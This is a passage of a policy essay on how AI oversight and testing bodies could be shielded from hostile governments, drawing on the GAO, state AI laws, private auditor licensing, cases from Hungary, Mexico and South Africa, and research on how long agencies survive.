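The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and has about 3,000 employees. It has repeatedly found that the Trump administration withheld money illegally. Until 1921 the government's chief auditors worked in the Treasury. Congress moved them out because it did not want the executive to audit itself.

The president appoints the GAO's head, the comptroller general, with the Senate's consent for a single 15-year term, but cannot dismiss them. Only Congress can do so, by impeachment or by passing a joint resolution for a stated fault after notice and a hearing. A joint resolution goes to the president like any bill, so Congress would need the president's agreement or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress has never removed a comptroller general.

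Presidents disliked this arrangement from the start. Woodrow Wilson vetoed the first version in 1920 because he thought a president should be able to fire the comptroller general, and Herbert Hoover tried to dismantle the office by executive order in 1932, according to Just Security. The protection has held since 2025, when Trump fired about 20 inspectors general but the GAO kept publishing findings against his administration.

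Choosing the GAO's next head is an easier way to change the agency. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025. By law, a bipartisan commission of members of Congress recommends at least three candidates to the president (Krawzak 2026, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*). The last search took more than a year. This time, after Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, members had 24 hours to suggest names (Heckman 2026, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*). On November 16, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, which the GAO had accused of breaking the law.

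Ueland told senators, "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). He had worked in the Senate for years, including as Republican staff director of its Budget Committee, so he knows the institution he would serve. Senator John Curtis, a Republican who had worried that the nomination was too partisan, was persuaded after Ueland promised to uphold the GAO's independence (Talking Points Memo, 2026, *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’*). A committee approved Ueland on December 1 by eight votes to seven, on party lines (Litman, 2026). Another Republican, Thom Tillis, has kept the nomination out of a planned group vote, so the Senate must consider it separately (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*).

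Lindgrensavage (2026) pointed out in *A Senate committee just advanced Russ Vought's deputy to be budget watchdog* that Ueland could stay until 2041 if the Senate confirms him. The rule that stopped presidents from firing an unwelcome auditor would protect him from the next president, and in practice from the next Congress. Each appointment matters more when the term is 15 years, so a law that gives an AI tester a long term also needs a strong rule about who chooses the tester. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, is a safer model because congressional leaders choose its director without the president, and the term lasts only four years.

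### What a body inside Congress may do

The Supreme Court limited the powers of congressional oversight bodies in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A deficit-reduction law had told the comptroller general to calculate how much to cut from each program, and had required the president to make those cuts. The Court held 7–2 that calculating the cuts was executive work, and that Congress could not give it to an official it could remove.

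An AI office in Congress could therefore test models, study accidents and publish its findings, but it could not license a model, fine a developer or order a recall. Those limits would matter little for an office that only produces information, and no White House official could order it to stop publishing, as officials reportedly ordered the US AI center to do.

Getting access to the models would be harder. The GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records but no general right to inspect a company's software. Developers could give an office in Congress access voluntarily, or a committee could issue a subpoena. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court accepted that Congress needs such powers to inform itself before it legislates. But the majority party controls most subpoenas, and a company could fight one in court until the model was out of date. The executive can also refuse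 to cooperate. The Trump administration already argues that the GAO has no authority over executive agencies because it belongs to the legislative branch (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*).

A proposal to move the inspectors general into the legislative branch involves the same trade-off between independence and access. Just Security favors the move because it would end the president's power to fire them. But inspectors general can now often read files directly in their agency's computer systems, and after the move they would have to request those files. Many can also carry out searches and make arrests, powers they might lose under *Bowsher*.

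An inspector general in Congress would, for example, need the Commerce Department to hand over the US AI center's unpublished assessments. If an agency refuses, Congress can apply pressure, but only when it is willing to confront the agency. It once used funding for the Commerce Department's top lawyer as leverage to make the department give its own inspector general records it had threatened to withhold.

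### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress has also closed one of its own expert bodies, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it set up in 1972 to explain science and technology to its members. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. The office published roughly 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defense. By the 1990s it had about 140 permanent staff and cost a little over $20 million a year.

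Republicans won both houses in 1994 and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. Critics said the office's reports often arrived too late to affect a vote and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives also thought it was biased, partly because it had doubted Ronald Reagan's missile defense plan. Congress gave it no money for 1996 beyond the cost of closing down, even though its balanced board had protected its reputation for fairness.

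Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still exists on paper and a single appropriation could revive it. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to restart it, but Congress never provided the money. By the end of 2026 the office had been without staff for longer than it had been open. A law that makes a body easy to restore helps little unless enough legislators want it back. Even the much larger GAO is not safe from losing its funding. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting its budget roughly in half, although the final spending law did not include that cut.

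### Who controls the Copyright Office?

A president can try to fire the head of an office even when the office is part of Congress. The US Copyright Office, which belongs to the Library of Congress, registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law, including how it applies to AI. In May 2025 it released a draft report that questioned some of AI companies' legal arguments for training on copyrighted works. The next day, Trump officials tried to fire Shira Perlmutter, the register of copyrights, who heads the office. They had just removed the librarian of Congress, who supervises the register, and replaced her with the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche.

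Perlmutter argued that Blanche had not lawfully become librarian and could not remove a legislative official. The administration replies, with some force, that the president appoints the librarian and that the Copyright Office issues rules that bind the public, which looks like executive work even though the office is part of the Library of Congress. An appeals court let Perlmutter stay in her job while she sued. On June 30, 2026, the day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left that order in place but said its decision was "not a ruling on the merits" (Roll Call, *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*, 2026). By October the administration was again asking the appeals court to let it remove her (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

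Perlmutter has kept her post for much longer than Slaughter or the inspectors general did, though the courts have not settled the legal basis for her keeping it. In June 2026, the House passed a bill by voice vote that would make the register a presidential appointee, Techdirt reported. If Congress wants an AI office that is clearly its own, congressional leaders should appoint the director, and the office should have no power to make rules for companies. Perlmutter's opponents would have a much weaker case if the Copyright Office had been set up this way.

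### California and New York

States can regulate AI companies without federal approval, and a president cannot fire state officials. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report with each new advanced model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

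*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that because companies have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose enough for officials to check their claims. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach but gives companies only 72 hours to report incidents. It creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services and relies on the attorney general for enforcement.

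Neither law sets a minimum number of staff or creates a laboratory like the US AI center. California's emergency office mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It has started to recruit people who know AI, including one who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, though another co-writer has gone to Anthropic. *Trust but Verify* says California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Until it does, state officials can check whether a company followed its published plan, but will struggle to tell whether a model is safe.

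The states' main strength is their attorneys general, who have lawyers, subpoena powers and long experience of suing large companies. In September 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI over a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). California could make those claims under laws much older than SB 53. Eight other attorneys general had filed separate but coordinated suits against the company in October (Zweifel-Keegan, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*).

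These cases mostly come after something has gone wrong, and courts may take years to decide them. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework (Minnesota Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*).

State bodies can also face hostile executives. A governor who disliked SB 53 could leave the emergency office without AI staff. California's attorney general is safer because voters elect that official separately. Companies can also lobby the legislature, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 before it passed.

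### The attempt to override state laws

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state AI laws by statute, and a federal agency can sometimes do so if Congress has given it the power, but an executive order alone cannot.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order that tried to get around this limit. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of a federal broadband program's money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement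 claiming that existing federal law already overrides some state AI rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the commission has no such power.

The administration has had more effect in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act, the only state law that Trump's order named, was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in areas such as employment and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and in April 2026 the Justice Department joined the case (Axios, 2026, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*). The state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until a judge had considered the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May, before any ruling, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on notices to the public.

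The lawsuit was not the only cause, since Colorado's governor had doubts about the original law when he signed it and legislators had already delayed it once. Still, a state that expects years of litigation against the federal government may compromise even if it would probably win. In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*).

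By late November, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling, Broadband Breakfast reported. Congress is the larger threat to state laws because nobody doubts its power to override them. But the bills before it range from a three-year ban on state rules for AI development to a national minimum that states could exceed.

### Private auditors with a public license

An independent verification organization would be a private firm that the government licenses to check developers' safety claims. In the usual proposal, the government sets a goal, such as preventing models from helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, and each licensed firm works out how to test whether models meet it. A developer brings its model to one of the firms, which either certifies it or explains what must change. The law could require certification, or it could give certified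 developers some protection in lawsuits. The licensing agency mainly oversees the firms, and it can revoke the license of one that keeps approving dangerous models.

Private auditing is attractive after *Slaughter* because the testers are not federal officials, so a president can't fire them. A private firm can also pay salaries closer to those of AI companies. The main weakness is that an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

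The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a way to weaken that incentive. A new federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers who opt in and decide which auditor examines which model. Because developers would not choose their auditors, an auditor could fail a model without losing a customer. But the fees would be voluntary, so a developer could presumably stop paying by opting out.

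The clearinghouse would also be vulnerable to a hostile executive. The proposal acknowledges that *Slaughter* will make agencies more partisan, and recommends that Congress make sure agencies can still oversee private auditors. But the clearinghouse would decide who may work as an auditor, which looks like executive power, so a president could probably fire the people who run it. Moving the testers into private firms protects them from dismissal, but the firms would still need a license that political appointees control.

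Private auditors that need government recognition are vulnerable to changes in political leadership, as American college accreditation shows. Students can receive federal aid only if their college is approved by a private accreditor that the Education Department recognizes. In 2016, under Barack Obama, the department withdrew recognition from the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools, which had approved large for-profit chains that later collapsed. The department restored recognition under Donald Trump in 2018 and withdrew it again under Joe Biden, with a final decision in 2022. The council's record gave officials good grounds to act, which is a reason to keep the power to revoke recognition, but officials can also use that power to remove a careful auditor.

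A licensed firm has better legal defenses than a dismissed official. Federal law normally requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to correct the problem before it withdraws a license, and a firm that loses its business clearly has standing to sue. But the firm may not survive long enough to benefit from these protections. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff. A statute on AI auditors could keep a license in force until a court rules, with an exception for fraud or for leaking a model.

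A patient licensor could weaken oversight without revoking any licenses, by licensing more lenient auditors. Suppose a clearinghouse assigns models at random among four strict auditors and one lenient one. The lenient firm gets about a fifth of them. If the licensor then accredits five more lenient firms, six models in ten will go to lenient auditors, and no strict firm will have a revoked license to challenge in court. If developers choose their own auditors, one lenient firm may be enough. Minimum standards written into the statute would help, but the licensor would still judge who met them.

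States could license the auditors instead, which would keep the licenses out of a president's control unless Congress preempted state law. Developers might then choose the most lenient state, much as Washington Mutual could have chosen its regulator.

### Several weak bodies or one strong one?

Having several oversight bodies helps only if no one person can disable them all. If each of three bodies has an even chance of surviving a hostile president, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail is one in eight. But three offices in the Commerce Department share a secretary and a budget, so they would probably fail together. An office in Congress, a state attorney general and a private auditor share much less, so they are less likely to fail together.

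| Hostile act | AI office in Congress | State enforcers | Private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president dismisses the head | Not possible if congressional leaders make the appointment | Not possible | Not possible, but the president may dismiss a federal licensor |
| Federal agencies act alone | They refuse to share records | They sue the state or withhold grants | They revoke licenses or license weaker firms |
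| Congress turns against it | It cuts off the money | It preempts the state law | It ends the audit requirement |
| AI companies resist | They refuse access | They lobby the state legislature | They stop paying or choose a lenient firm |

Oversight by Congress, states or private auditors could survive a hostile president better than an ordinary federal office could, but Congress can stop all three, normally only with the president's signature. If Congress and the president agree, AI oversight would not be safe anywhere in the federal government and would have little protection in the states. It is doubtful that a body should survive in that case, since two elected branches would have openly decided to end it.

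Overlapping oversight has already kept some scrutiny going. While the US AI center was publishing little about American models in autumn 2026, state attorneys general were investigating and suing OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly expanding its own inquiry into AI developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. If the president ordered the commission to drop its inquiry, the state cases would continue, but they would not replace the center's tests, because prosecutors look for legal violations and may never examine what a model can do.

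Some of the burden of having several overseers falls on companies. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network on a Monday, its developer may have to notify New York by Thursday and California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if patients are in danger. The two states also define an incident differently. For companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, an extra form is a small burden. Conflicting orders would be worse. For example, one body might require a developer to publish a weakness that another had told it to keep secret until customers had fixed it.

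Duplication does more harm when expertise is scarce. Sixty good testers in one office can cover cyberattacks, biology and loss of control in some depth, but six offices with ten testers each would probably all run the same basic tests. Each office would also need secure access to unreleased models, which gives thieves more places to attack. And when several bodies are responsible for the same risk, each may assume that another is checking it.

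Sharing test results with several offices costs much less than having each office run its own tests. A statute could keep most of the testers in one office and require them to send each finished report to the GAO and designated state officials on the same day they send it to the commerce secretary. Sensitive details would go only to recipients with security clearance. A hostile executive could still stop further testing, but could not keep finished reports secret by controlling a single office.

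## Oversight bodies in other countries

The US Supreme Court limits how far Congress can protect an official from the president. Other constitutions let a legislature require a two-thirds vote to dismiss the head of an oversight body, and members of the European Union (EU) also answer to an outside court. Governments in Hungary, Mexico and South Africa have tested these protections.

### Three Hungarian officials

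In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties' votes. The new government soon came into conflict with the Fiscal Council, the data protection commissioner and the governor of the central bank. EU law protected the three to very different degrees.

Hungary's parliament created the Fiscal Council in 2008, during an international rescue of the country's finances, to check the government's budget figures. It unanimously elected the council's three members to nine-year terms, long enough to outlast two elections. The council had its own economists, but it could not block a budget and had no European protection.

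In late 2010, Hungary's Fiscal Council called the forecasts behind the 2011 budget grossly optimistic. A Fidesz member proposed cutting nearly all the council's funding, and parliament then disbanded its staff and dismissed its members, officially to save money. Kopits, the council's former chair, thought that probably only EU minimum standards could have prevented this (*Independent Fiscal Institutions*, 2011). Kopits had lost his own job, but the British economist Simon Wren-Lewis also concluded that the government had "effectively abolished" the council (*Uncertain times in Hungary*, Mainly Macro, 2012).

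Hungary's Fiscal Council never legally closed, and it describes itself as having worked since 2009. After it was restructured, it had no staff and consisted of an unpaid part-time chair, the central bank governor and the head of the state audit office. The 2011 constitution then gave this weaker council a veto over the budget while public debt exceeds half of national income. The president may dissolve parliament if it has no budget by the end of March, so a council of Viktor Orbán's appointees could have forced a later government into an early election by vetoing its budget.

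András Jóri, the data protection commissioner, had more protection. Parliament had elected him in 2008 for six years and could remove him early only by a two-thirds vote and on limited grounds, such as failing to do his job for 90 days. According to *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* (Privacy Laws & Business), he had carried out high-profile investigations of the government's own data practices. Fidesz had the votes to remove him but would have needed to show one of the grounds. It abolished his office instead. On January 1, 2012, a new data protection authority took over his files, and a transitional clause in the new constitution ended his term. The president appointed the prime minister's nominee, Attila Péterfalvi, to run the authority for nine years.

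### *Commission v Hungary*

An EU directive required data protection authorities to act with "complete independence", and the European Commission sued Hungary for breaching that requirement. Hungary replied that the phrase protected an authority's daily work but did not entitle any particular person to run it. In *Parliament passed the amendment of the data protection law*, the Hungarian Government stressed that nobody could give the new authority instructions. Hungary also argued that it was free to change its model of supervision, and that András Jóri, the previous commissioner, had said he did not want the new post.

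In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Hungary's reasons for ending its data protection commissioner's term early when it reorganized the office. The court reasoned that if a government can end a term this way, the official may start trying to please the government long before it does so, which the judgment calls "prior compliance". A country may still reorganize its authority, but it must let the person in charge finish the term, especially when the old and new bodies do essentially the same work. This applies even if the country makes the change in its constitution.

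This rule deals with a weakness in many laws against dismissal, which forbid firing the official but say nothing about abolishing the job.

The ruling helped Jóri much less. It came on April 8, 2014, more than two years after he had left and less than six months before his term would have ended. The court can declare that a country has broken EU law, but the country chooses how to fix the violation. Hungary had argued that it could reinstate Jóri only by cutting Péterfalvi's term short, which would repeat the offense. The judges refused to guarantee Péterfalvi's position, and Privacy Laws & Business took this to imply that Jóri should return. The government instead compensated Jóri, and Péterfalvi kept the post.

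The Commission's first letter, sent in January 2012, also objected that the new law made it too easy to remove the authority's head. Hungary tightened the removal rules within three months, before the case reached court. This was a gain for the authority, although the first person to benefit was the official the government had just chosen.

Hungary's government lowered the retirement age for judges, which removed about the most senior tenth of the judiciary. In 2012 the EU court ruled that this was age discrimination. The government later reported that 152 judges had been reinstated, but only 21 of them to their former leadership posts. Scheppele, Kochenov and Grabowska-Moroz doubt even those figures in *EU Values Are Law, after All*, and describe the European Commission's problem as "losing through winning". In 2018, when Poland tried to retire its Supreme Court judges early, the EU court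 ordered it to stop while the case was pending. The order came about three months after the retirements took effect, and the judges returned to work. It worked because it came before the government could fill the seats, though the government later brought the Supreme Court under its influence in other ways.

The central bank governor, András Simor, had the best protection of the three. The EU's treaties allow a governor's dismissal only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job, and let the governor appeal directly to the EU court. Kopits credits opposition from the European Central Bank with defeating attempts to oust Simor. The government cut his pay by about three-quarters, but he stayed until his term ended in March 2013. Orbán then gave the job to his economy minister, a choice European law did not control.

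### Mexico's constitutional regulators

Mexico put its regulators into the constitution to protect them from the president. One was the transparency institute, INAI, which could order almost any public body to release documents. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador attacked it for years as expensive and useless against corruption. He could not abolish INAI because his coalition had a majority in both houses of Congress but not the two-thirds of the Senate that a constitutional amendment requires.

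López Obrador could still stop INAI from working. It had seven seats and needed five commissioners for a quorum. In March 2023 he vetoed two people the Senate had chosen for empty seats, and a sitting commissioner's term expired at the end of the month, leaving four. INAI could not decide appeals until August, when the Supreme Court allowed the four to meet without a quorum. By then thousands of appeals were waiting.

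In the June 2024 elections the governing coalition won 83 of the Senate's 128 seats, and three opposition senators soon joined it. On November 28 the Senate voted 86 to 42, exactly the number needed, to abolish INAI and six other bodies, including the competition and telecommunications regulators. Most state legislatures approved the amendment within weeks. Nobody could usefully challenge it in court because another amendment that autumn had barred judges from reviewing constitutional changes. INAI closed in March 2025. People who are refused government documents now appeal to an anti-corruption ministry whose head the president appoints.

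The government had a strong democratic case. López Obrador published the plan four months before the election, his party campaigned on it and won easily, and Congress followed the procedure for amending the constitution. But one election also allowed the government to abolish the body that citizens would have used to find out how it was governing.

The constitution therefore kept INAI in existence for about six years under a president who wanted it gone, but did not keep it working throughout. The competition and telecommunications regulators did slightly better. Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada contains commitments about both fields, and legislators gave the replacement bodies more independence than originally planned. INAI had no comparable treaty protection.

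### South Africa's Public Protector

The Public Protector investigates misconduct in South Africa's government and can order officials to put it right. The 1996 constitution gives the post a single seven-year term and forbids anyone to interfere with its work. At least 60% of the National Assembly must approve a candidate. The Assembly can remove the Public Protector only by a two-thirds vote, after a committee finds misconduct, incapacity or incompetence.

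In March 2014 Thuli Madonsela, South Africa's Public Protector, reported that President Jacob Zuma had unduly benefited from state spending of about 246 million rand on his private home, and told him to repay part of it. Ministers produced a rival report that cleared him, and a deputy defense minister accused her of working for the CIA, then withdrew the claim. Removing her required a two-thirds vote in the National Assembly. After that year's election the governing African National Congress (ANC) held 249 of the 400 seats, 18 too few to remove her without opposition votes, and she served her full term. In 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that her orders were binding unless a court set them aside, and Zuma repaid 7.8 million rand.

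The tenure of her successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, tested how the rules handle a bad officeholder. Courts threw out several of her reports, including one that told parliament to start changing the central bank's constitutional mandate. In 2019 the Constitutional Court upheld an order that she pay part of the bank's legal costs herself. The Assembly removed her by 318 votes to 43 in September 2023, more than three years after the first motion and only about a month before her term ended. The main opposition party voted with the ANC.

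The two-thirds rule protected a Public Protector whom the courts supported, but it did not prevent the removal of one whom they had repeatedly criticized. Removing that poor official was slow, which is a drawback of making good officials hard to remove.

The constitution is weaker on suspension, because the president alone may suspend the Public Protector once a committee has started removal proceedings. Cyril Ramaphosa suspended Mkhwebane in June 2022, days after she began investigating a theft of cash from his farm. A lower court thought the suspension might have been retaliation, but the Constitutional Court upheld it. Her deputy took over as acting Public Protector, cleared Ramaphosa of breaking ethics rules, and later got the permanent job. The deputy may well have been right, but the law should not let a president under investigation choose when to suspend the investigator.

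### When two-thirds is hard to reach

A two-thirds rule only helps while the government is short of two-thirds.

| Case | Votes needed | Governing side's seats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's new constitution, 2011 | 258 of 386 | 263 | Jóri's term ended early |
| Mexico's Senate, 2024 | 86 of 128 | 86, after three defections | INAI abolished |
| South Africa, 2014 to 2016 | 267 of 400 | 249 | Madonsela served her full term |
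| South Africa, 2023 | 267 of 400 | 230 | Mkhwebane removed with opposition votes |

Voting systems largely explain why a two-thirds requirement protects oversight bodies far better in South Africa than in Hungary. In Hungary, Fidesz and its ally won 68% of the seats with about 53% of the vote. Mexico's governing coalition won nearly three-quarters of the lower house with about 54%. South Africa distributes seats almost exactly in proportion to votes, so a party there needs the support of about two-thirds of voters to win two-thirds of the seats.

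A supermajority can also change hands, as it did in April 2026, when Orbán's opponents won a constitutional majority. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) explains that they first passed a retroactive eight-year limit on serving as prime minister, which in practice stops Orbán from returning to office. In July they made it possible to remove the president, whom the old parliament had elected, if he refuses to sign a constitutional amendment. New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) reports that the measure passed by 139 votes to 6, and that Fidesz boycotted the vote, calling the measure anti-democratic. The new government says it is restoring the rule of law, and it has a better claim to that aim than Orbán had. But it is using the same method that removed Jóri, and the next party to win two-thirds of the seats can use it too.

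### Britain's institute and political support

The UK AI Security Institute has almost none of these protections. It has no founding statute and has always been part of a government department. Its formal protections are as weak as those of the US AI center, but it has several times the money and staff.

It also has more influence. Its work informs regulation, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, according to Transformer. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025.

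Political support explains more of the gap than design does, since the two bodies have such similar legal foundations. A Conservative government founded the institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. Both saw it as a way for Britain to have influence in a field that American and Chinese companies dominate. Britain also has fewer large AI developers to lobby its ministers. The institute adapted to the new government too. In February 2025 it changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias or free speech, four months before the US center made a similar change.

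No British government has yet been hostile to the AI Security Institute. Labour said in 2024 that it would make the institute independent by law, but it has not done so. A hostile prime minister could therefore close the institute without legislation.

A statute would at least slow the abolition of an oversight body. In August 2010 a British minister announced the abolition of the Audit Commission, which audited local councils in England. The commission was set up by statute, so the government needed an act of Parliament to abolish it, and it did not close until March 2015. It had lost most of its staff and its audit work well before then. A governing party with a reliable majority in the House of Commons can pass such an act whenever it has time.

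Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility checks the government's economic forecasts, much as Hungary's council once did. The finance minister appoints the office's leaders, but British law lets a House of Commons committee veto both their appointment and their dismissal, Kopits notes. Parliament could pass a short act giving the head of the AI Security Institute the same protection, which Congress could not give an executive official.

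### The EU's AI authorities

The EU's AI Act divides supervision between national authorities, which oversee most AI systems, and the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. The national authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Each country must give them enough money, equipment and permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI. It must also report to the European Commission every two years on whether these resources are adequate, so a government that underfunds its authority has to report the shortfall to an outside body.

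The AI Act does not give the heads of these authorities a fixed term, list the grounds for dismissing them, or promise them the "complete independence" that decided Jóri's case. These omissions matter because the EU court enforces the specific guarantees in each law. In 2016 it ruled against Spain for ending two officials' terms early when it merged its telecommunications regulator into a larger body, but the court relied on EU telecommunications law, which expressly restricted such dismissals. In an earlier case, it ruled against Austria because the country's data protection authority was formally part of the civil service (Peers 2014). An AI authority inside an economics ministry would probably pass the AI Act's looser test.

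Countries must assign oversight of high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts to their data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions, which gives overseers in these areas stronger protection. An official who examines police face recognition may therefore be much harder to remove than one who examines software for screening job applicants.

A newer ruling may help the others. In April 2026, in a case over Hungary's restrictions on material about gay and transgender people, the EU court made the Union's founding values, including the rule of law, enforceable, according to I-CONnect's *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable*. A government that dismantled its AI authority as part of a wider attack on independent institutions might now face a case for violating those values, though one that only replaced an inconvenient director probably would not.

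The AI Office has less formal independence than the national authorities. The Commission created it by its own decision in January 2024 as part of its digital policy department. The enforcement powers legally belong to the Commission, which entrusts the work to the office. If the Commission's leaders wanted to avoid a trade dispute with Washington, they could tell the office to treat an American developer leniently. The Commission's own AI supervisors do not have to meet the standard of independence that it enforced against Hungary.

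The office's position still has advantages. Commissioners may not take instructions from any national government, so a leader like Orbán could not dismiss the office's staff or stop an investigation. The Commission could reorganize the office, but it would need the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of member countries to drop the duties in the Act. An independent scientific panel can also formally alert the office to a dangerous model, though the Commission selects the panel's experts and decides whether to act on their alerts.

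### What the protections bought

The outside court's ruling set a rule for every data protection authority in the EU, but it came too late to save Jóri's job. The two-thirds rule kept Madonsela in office throughout a fight with her president because the governing party lacked the votes to remove her. INAI had a similar rule but lost months of work even before the government gained the votes to abolish the agency. Political favor gave the British institute money and access that none of the others got from a court or constitution, but ministers can withdraw that favor at any time.

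These protections matter at different times. Political favor helps most while a body is hiring staff and building a reputation. A supermajority rule matters once that favor ends, and an outside court matters once the government has the votes to change the rules. An AI body with all three would be well protected, provided the court could do as it did in Poland and suspend a dismissal before the government filled the post.

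American drafters can use only some of these protections. No foreign court can order a president to keep an official in office, and Congress cannot entrench a statute, because a later Congress can repeal a two-thirds rule by a simple majority. Congress could require that when the executive reorganizes an AI office, its director moves to the successor body for the rest of the term. Since *Slaughter*, that would help only a director the president cannot dismiss at will.

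U.S. states have more ways to protect an oversight body than the federal government does. In California, the legislature cannot repeal a law that voters passed by ballot initiative unless the initiative allows it or the voters agree. An AI testing office created by initiative would have some of the protection that Mexico's constitution gave INAI, and a governor's allies in the legislature could not abolish it on their own. They could still underfund it, unless the initiative also fixed its budget.

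## Which agencies last: the statistical record and the role of political support

Most of the bodies described so far got into trouble, so they can't show how often agencies end or what the survivors have in common. To find out, political scientists have listed hundreds of US agencies, noted how Congress or a president designed each one, and checked how long it lasted. Their results support writing an agency into statute more strongly than they support giving it a board. The studies don't measure whether the surviving agencies still did their jobs.

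### How often agencies end

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman compared the organizations inside US executive departments in 1923 with those of 1973. Of the 175 he identified from 1923, 27 (about 15%) were gone by 1973. This seemed to confirm the old belief that government agencies almost never disappear.

But his method missed agencies that were both created and ended between the two dates. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the government's own manual to trace 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had ended. The article gives the figure as 62%, which does not match its own counts.

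Lewis defines termination broadly, counting an agency as terminated if it closed outright or if its name, location and functions all changed. Some of an agency's work can therefore continue after the agency ends. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Transportation Department.

These studies compare risks using a hazard rate, the chance that an agency that has survived so far will end in the next year. Suppose 100 testing offices open together and four close in the first year. The hazard rate that year is 4%. If 12 of the remaining 96 close in the second year, the rate is 12.5%, because it counts only the offices that were still open when the year began. Small differences in the rate add up over time. After ten years at a steady 4%, about 66 of the 100 offices would still be open, compared with only 50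 at 6.7%.

The increase from 4% to 6.7% is about the effect Lewis found for an unfriendly president, meaning one from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The hazard of termination was also about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, since an agency's defenders are more likely to control the presidency or a chamber of Congress under divided government. The hazard more than tripled when one party had held both branches at the agency's creation and the other party later held both. Agencies created by statute faced about half the hazard of those created by executive action.

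The US AI center was created by executive action under a Democratic president and a divided Congress, and in 2025 it faced a Republican president and a Republican Congress. Lewis's estimates, multiplied together, imply that its risk of termination was roughly 3.3 times what it would have been under another Democratic president and divided government, and that a statute would have cut that risk by about half. The center survived, which is quite possible even when the risk is high.

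Britain shows a similar pattern. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers were more likely to close agencies created by earlier ministers, but no more likely to close agencies that missed their performance targets.

In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) studied federal programs instead of agencies, looked at cuts and restructuring as well as closure, and found that all three were common. They argue that programs are most likely to be cut, changed or ended when the party makeup of Congress differs substantially from when they were enacted. This broader measure suits AI testing better, because an office that kept its name but lost half its money would count as a survivor in Lewis's data.

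### Statutes, fixed terms and boards

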